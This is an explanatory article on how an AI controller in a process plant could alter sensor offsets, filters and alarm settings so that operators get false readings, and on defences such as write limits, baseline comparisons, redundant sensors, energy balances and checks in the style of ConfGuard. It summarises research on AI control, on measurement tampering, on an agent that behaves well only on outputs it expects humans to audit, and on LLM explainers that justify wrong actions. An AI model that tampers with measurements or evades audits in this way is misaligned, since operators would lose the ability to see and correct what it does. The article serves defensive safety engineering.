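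| Range | 0 °C to between 200 and 250 °C, with both copies changed together | Loop responds up to 25% more strongly to each degree of error |

The limit on the offset has to apply to the total change, since many small writes can add up to a large one. Engineers also need to consider the limits together. If the offset, filter and on-delay were all at their limits in the dangerous direction, the alarm would sound at a true 193.4 °C on the 2 °C-a-minute ramp, leaving operators 3.3 minutes before the trip instead of 5. If they need 4 minutes to respond, these limits are too loose, even though each seems small on its own.

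Limits on writes can also block a needed correction. If the sensor really reads 5 °C high, the controller can correct only 2 °C of the error, and a technician has to correct the rest. That seems a reasonable use of a technician's time, because an error that large may mean the sensor is failing.

A plant could also make each change to a measurement setting expire unless someone confirms it. FieldComm Group mentions maximum time limits for bypasses, in which technicians temporarily disable a safety function to test it. A calibration offset could similarly revert to its old value after, for example, eight hours.

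But the old value isn't always safer. Suppose the sensor reads 5 °C low and the controller correctly adds 5 °C. If nobody confirms the write in time, it will expire, the false reading will return, and the loop will heat the liquid to 185 °C. The system should therefore alert a person before a write expires, and engineers should decide for each setting which value is safer to fall back on.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

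*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most prominent official advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and covers both machine learning and language-model agents.

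The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions.

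The agencies also recommend fail-safes that return an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. This would only partly fix the vessel's problem, because the replacement controller would still receive measurements with the −5 °C offset. They also recommend keeping a known good state and restoring from backup when necessary, which would remove the offset if the backup includes the transmitter's settings.

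They recommend controlling who can view or modify operational data and including AI systems in the plant's data integrity program. They also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

The guidance doesn't mention transmitter ranges, calibration offsets, filters or alarm deadbands. It advises adding points for human intervention where AI is "actively updating control logic". A plant could follow that advice and still let an agent change a filter setting, because filter settings aren't usually considered control logic. Plants that adopt the guidance should therefore add measurement settings to their lists of controlled changes.

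### How false readings weaken oversight

Hazard analysis is a more systematic way to see what the operators lose. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts draw the control loops, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and trace their causes.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to systems that contain AI. In its basic model, humans are the controller and the AI is part of the process they control. The paper does not cover automated AI controllers, so its analysis best fits the operators who supervise the vessel's AI controller.

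Incorrect, missing or delayed feedback can cause unsafe control. A calibration offset makes the operators' feedback incorrect, and a filter delays it. A long on-delay can prevent an alarm from sounding at all.

STPA also sorts unsafe actions into four types, and these settings could cause most of them. The offset might keep operators from cutting the steam when they should. A long filter might make them cut it too late. A wide deadband might make them cool the vessel for too long while they wait for the alarm to clear. The fourth type is an unnecessary action, such as cutting the steam because an offset makes the reading too high.

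Barrett and colleagues note that control often degrades gradually before an accident, and they recommend regular audits and procedures for managing changes to catch this. In their worked example, an AI agent that monitors chat messages for bomb threats can predict which of its outputs humans will sample, so it behaves well only on those. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests that audits of measurement settings shouldn't follow a schedule the AI controller can see.

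### Comparing settings with a saved copy

The simplest way to detect a harmful change is to compare the live settings with an approved copy stored where the controller can't alter it. If the approved offset is 0 °C and the live one is −5 °C, the comparison reveals the difference even though the screen shows a steady 180 °C. The comparison should cover the transmitter's settings, the control system's copy of the range, and the alarm settings.

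Many plants would first have to correct their records. UL reports that data on smart instruments almost always differ between a plant's control, maintenance and safety systems. Suppose a plant has 3,000 instruments and 2% of them have legitimate changes that nobody recorded. The first comparison would produce 60 discrepancies, and staff could easily miss a harmful write among them. Once staff have resolved these, new discrepancies should be rare enough to investigate individually.

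A daily comparison would also miss any change that someone reversed before the next comparison, so the plant needs a log of individual writes. Matching settings don't prove that the reading is right. A sensor can drift by 5 °C while its configuration stays identical to the approved copy, and finding that error takes a second source of information about the process.

### Redundant sensors

The vessel already has a second temperature sensor, which the trip uses. After the −5 °C offset, the control sensor reads 180 °C and the trip's sensor reads 185 °C. If the two normally agree within 2 °C, software could warn the operators about the difference within minutes. Someone would then have to check which sensor is wrong.

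With three sensors, a controller can use the middle reading. If two sensors read 185 and 186 °C and the third reads 180 °C because of a false offset, the controller uses 185 °C. One false offset then hardly affects control of the vessel, but the disagreement still needs investigating.

Sensors of the same kind can fail together. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1% chance of a dangerous error in a given year. Both would be wrong in 0.01% of years if their errors were independent, but in about 0.06% if 5% of each sensor's errors came from a shared cause, such as a faulty calibration instrument. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue summary, the design requirements in *IEC 61511-1:2016* include measures against such common-cause failures. Using different types of sensor and calibrating them at different times would help.

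A controller that can write to several sensors can cause errors in all of them at once. Its writes aren't random, so multiplying the sensors' failure rates doesn't give a useful estimate of the risk that they are all wrong together. Each comparison between sensors needs at least one whose settings the controller can't change.

### Mass and energy balances

Engineers can also check a reading against the physics of the process. For a tank with cross-section A and level h, the volume changes at the rate

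A·dh/dt = inflow − outflow

if the liquid's density stays constant. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 10 square metres, with 52 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 50 flowing out. The extra 2 cubic metres should raise the level by 20 cm every hour. If the indicated level is still flat after three hours, 6 cubic metres of liquid are unaccounted for, equivalent to 60 cm of level.

Meter errors determine how soon this gap is convincing. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error could be as large as 1.02 cubic metres an hour. If the level reading is accurate to 2 cm, the change between two readings could be wrong by 4 cm, or 0.4 cubic metres. After t hours, the gap is larger than ordinary errors can explain if

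2t > 1.02t + 0.4

which is true after about 25 minutes. A gap of 1 cubic metre an hour would never pass this test, because the flow meters alone could account for it however long it lasted.

A level transmitter at the top of its range would produce a flat reading like this, and so would a stuck gauge. But one of the flow meters could also be wrong, or the tank could have a leak or an unmeasured outlet. The balance therefore shows only that the instruments and the assumed piping can't all be right. During the Texas City startup, a flow meter falsely showed liquid leaving the tower, so a balance based on that meter would have been less reliable.

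The balance can't reveal a constant offset in the level, but software could detect when someone writes one, because the apparent volume would change suddenly. An offset of −20 cm, for example, would make 2 cubic metres of liquid seem to vanish at once.

An energy balance can detect a constant offset in the heated vessel's temperature reading. The liquid enters at 20 °C, and its final temperature depends on how much heat the steam supplies to each kilogram. Suppose the vessel is at 185 °C but the display shows 180 °C, little heat escapes, and the flow measurements are accurate enough to calculate the temperature rise to within 2%. The balance then gives a temperature between 181.7 and 188.3 °C, which rules out 180 °C. If the offset were −3 °C, the vessel would be at 183 °C when the display showed 180 °C. The balance would give 179.7 to 186.3 °C, so it would not reveal the offset.

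Balances depend on other instruments, and the AI controller may be able to change their settings too. A wrong range on a flow meter could hide a gap as well as create one. Engineers therefore need to lock the settings of every instrument used in the balance, or at least use some instruments that the controller can't write to. The software that calculates the balance and its alarm threshold needs the same protection.

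### The 2023 measurement-tampering benchmark

AI safety researchers have studied a version of this problem that involves text instead of instruments. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets in which each example came with several measurements of whether a desired outcome had occurred. When every measurement was positive, a detector had to decide whether the outcome was real or the measurements had been faked.

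The detector could learn from a trusted set of examples in which the measurements were known to be accurate. For the vessel, the equivalent would be records from the weeks after a technician checked the sensor. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

Later that year, the same group described tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a strong model with supervision that is reliable only on easier cases. The 2023 scores are mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's, but the setup is still relevant to a plant, where staff can verify only some readings.

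### An explainer that missed a 600 MW offset

Many plants may rely on a language model to tell operators what an AI controller is doing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested whether a model in this role would detect false measurements. The agent in the test tracked German electricity demand from historical data and adjusted generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini wrote a sentence explaining the agent's action.

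The researchers added 600 MW to the demand readings for ten steps. This was about 1.5 times the agent's usual error of 403 MW. The agent's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 MW, or roughly 0.9% of grid capacity, and recovered within three steps after the false readings stopped.

The researchers counted an explanation as flagging a problem if it pointed out a discrepancy, called the reading suspicious or suggested checking it. None of the 30 explanations written during those ten steps did any of these. Instead, the models fluently explained why the agent's actions made sense given the false demand.

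The explainers had little chance of catching the error. Each saw one step at a time, had no independent measure of demand, and was prompted to focus on practical implications rather than the maths. The researchers tried only one size of offset and didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The models were also old by the end of 2026. Raval and colleagues suggest giving the explainer a second source of demand data, a longer history, or an instruction to look for inconsistencies, but tested none of these.

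They also gave each model 20 cases in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner ranked an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini in 19. The prompt invited a justification by asking why the agent had chosen the action. Even so, engineers who approve calibration changes shouldn't rely on a model's explanation that the sensor reads high, and each change request should include the technician's measurement.

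### ConfGuard

Another approach is to put fixed checks between the agent and the plant. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) designed two such checks in *ConfGuard* for language-model agents that schedule maintenance. A separate model uses sensor data to predict how many operating cycles a machine has left. The agent then orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or nothing. Both checks and their settings are stored outside the agent, where it can't change them.

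The first check uses a physical rule: a machine's remaining life can't go up, and it can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Predictions are capped, so a healthy machine may stay at the cap for a while. If the model predicted 80 cycles five cycles ago, it should now predict about 75. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, a prediction of 40 would be far out of range, and the software would send the case to a person. This example uses a single earlier prediction, but the real check compares each new prediction with the median of up to 30 earlier ones, excluding any that were rejected.

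The second check uses a fixed rule to derive a maintenance decision from the same prediction. If the agent's decision differs, the agent gets one more try before the case goes to a person.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the first check on 10,196 stretches of data from 100 simulated jet engines. They assumed an attacker who could distort the sensor data and knew the check's tolerance. When the check only required predictions to fall within a fixed range, the attacker could trigger needless urgent maintenance in 52.9% of healthy cases and hide an approaching failure in 15.1% of critical cases. With the physical rule, these figures fell to 4.6% and zero. The check sent 2.7% of undistorted cases to a person, within the target of 5%.

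The researchers then ran both checks with Qwen3-14B as the agent. With the checks, distorted sensor data led to a harmful decision in 12% of the cases where harm was possible, compared with 54% when the agent had only a protective prompt. Misleading text planted in maintenance documents never changed the agent's decision with the checks, but did so in 29% of cases with only the prompt.

The second check alone made the sensor attack worse, and the agent made harmful decisions in 88% of cases. Without the check, the agent sometimes hedged by ordering an inspection, which happened to be safe, but the check made it follow the decision that matched the false prediction. A validator that used the vessel's false reading might likewise reject a cautious request to reduce the steam because the screen showed exactly 180 °C.

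ConfGuard also did much worse against persistent distortion. When the false data changed gradually, the accepted predictions shifted the check's reference history, and false calls for urgent maintenance were possible in 63.8% of healthy cases. Updating the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced this to 48%. Inspecting every 50 cycles gave 65.5%, slightly worse than the original method, because the reference was out of date.

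An attacker could also overload the people who review escalated cases. One distortion sent 96.1% of cases to a person. Such an attack wouldn't directly cause a wrong decision, but it would stop the agent from doing useful work.

The experiments involved outside attackers and simulated engines or recorded data, not an agent that changed its own transmitter, but a similar check could still work on the vessel. Closing the steam valve completely from its normal 50% opening would cool the liquid by at most about 4 °C in 20 seconds. If the unfiltered reading fell by 5 °C between two samples, the software could flag the drop as suspicious, although a surge of cold liquid might also cause it. A slower change in the offset would pass this check, so the reading would also need regular comparison with a temperature measurement that the controller can't alter.
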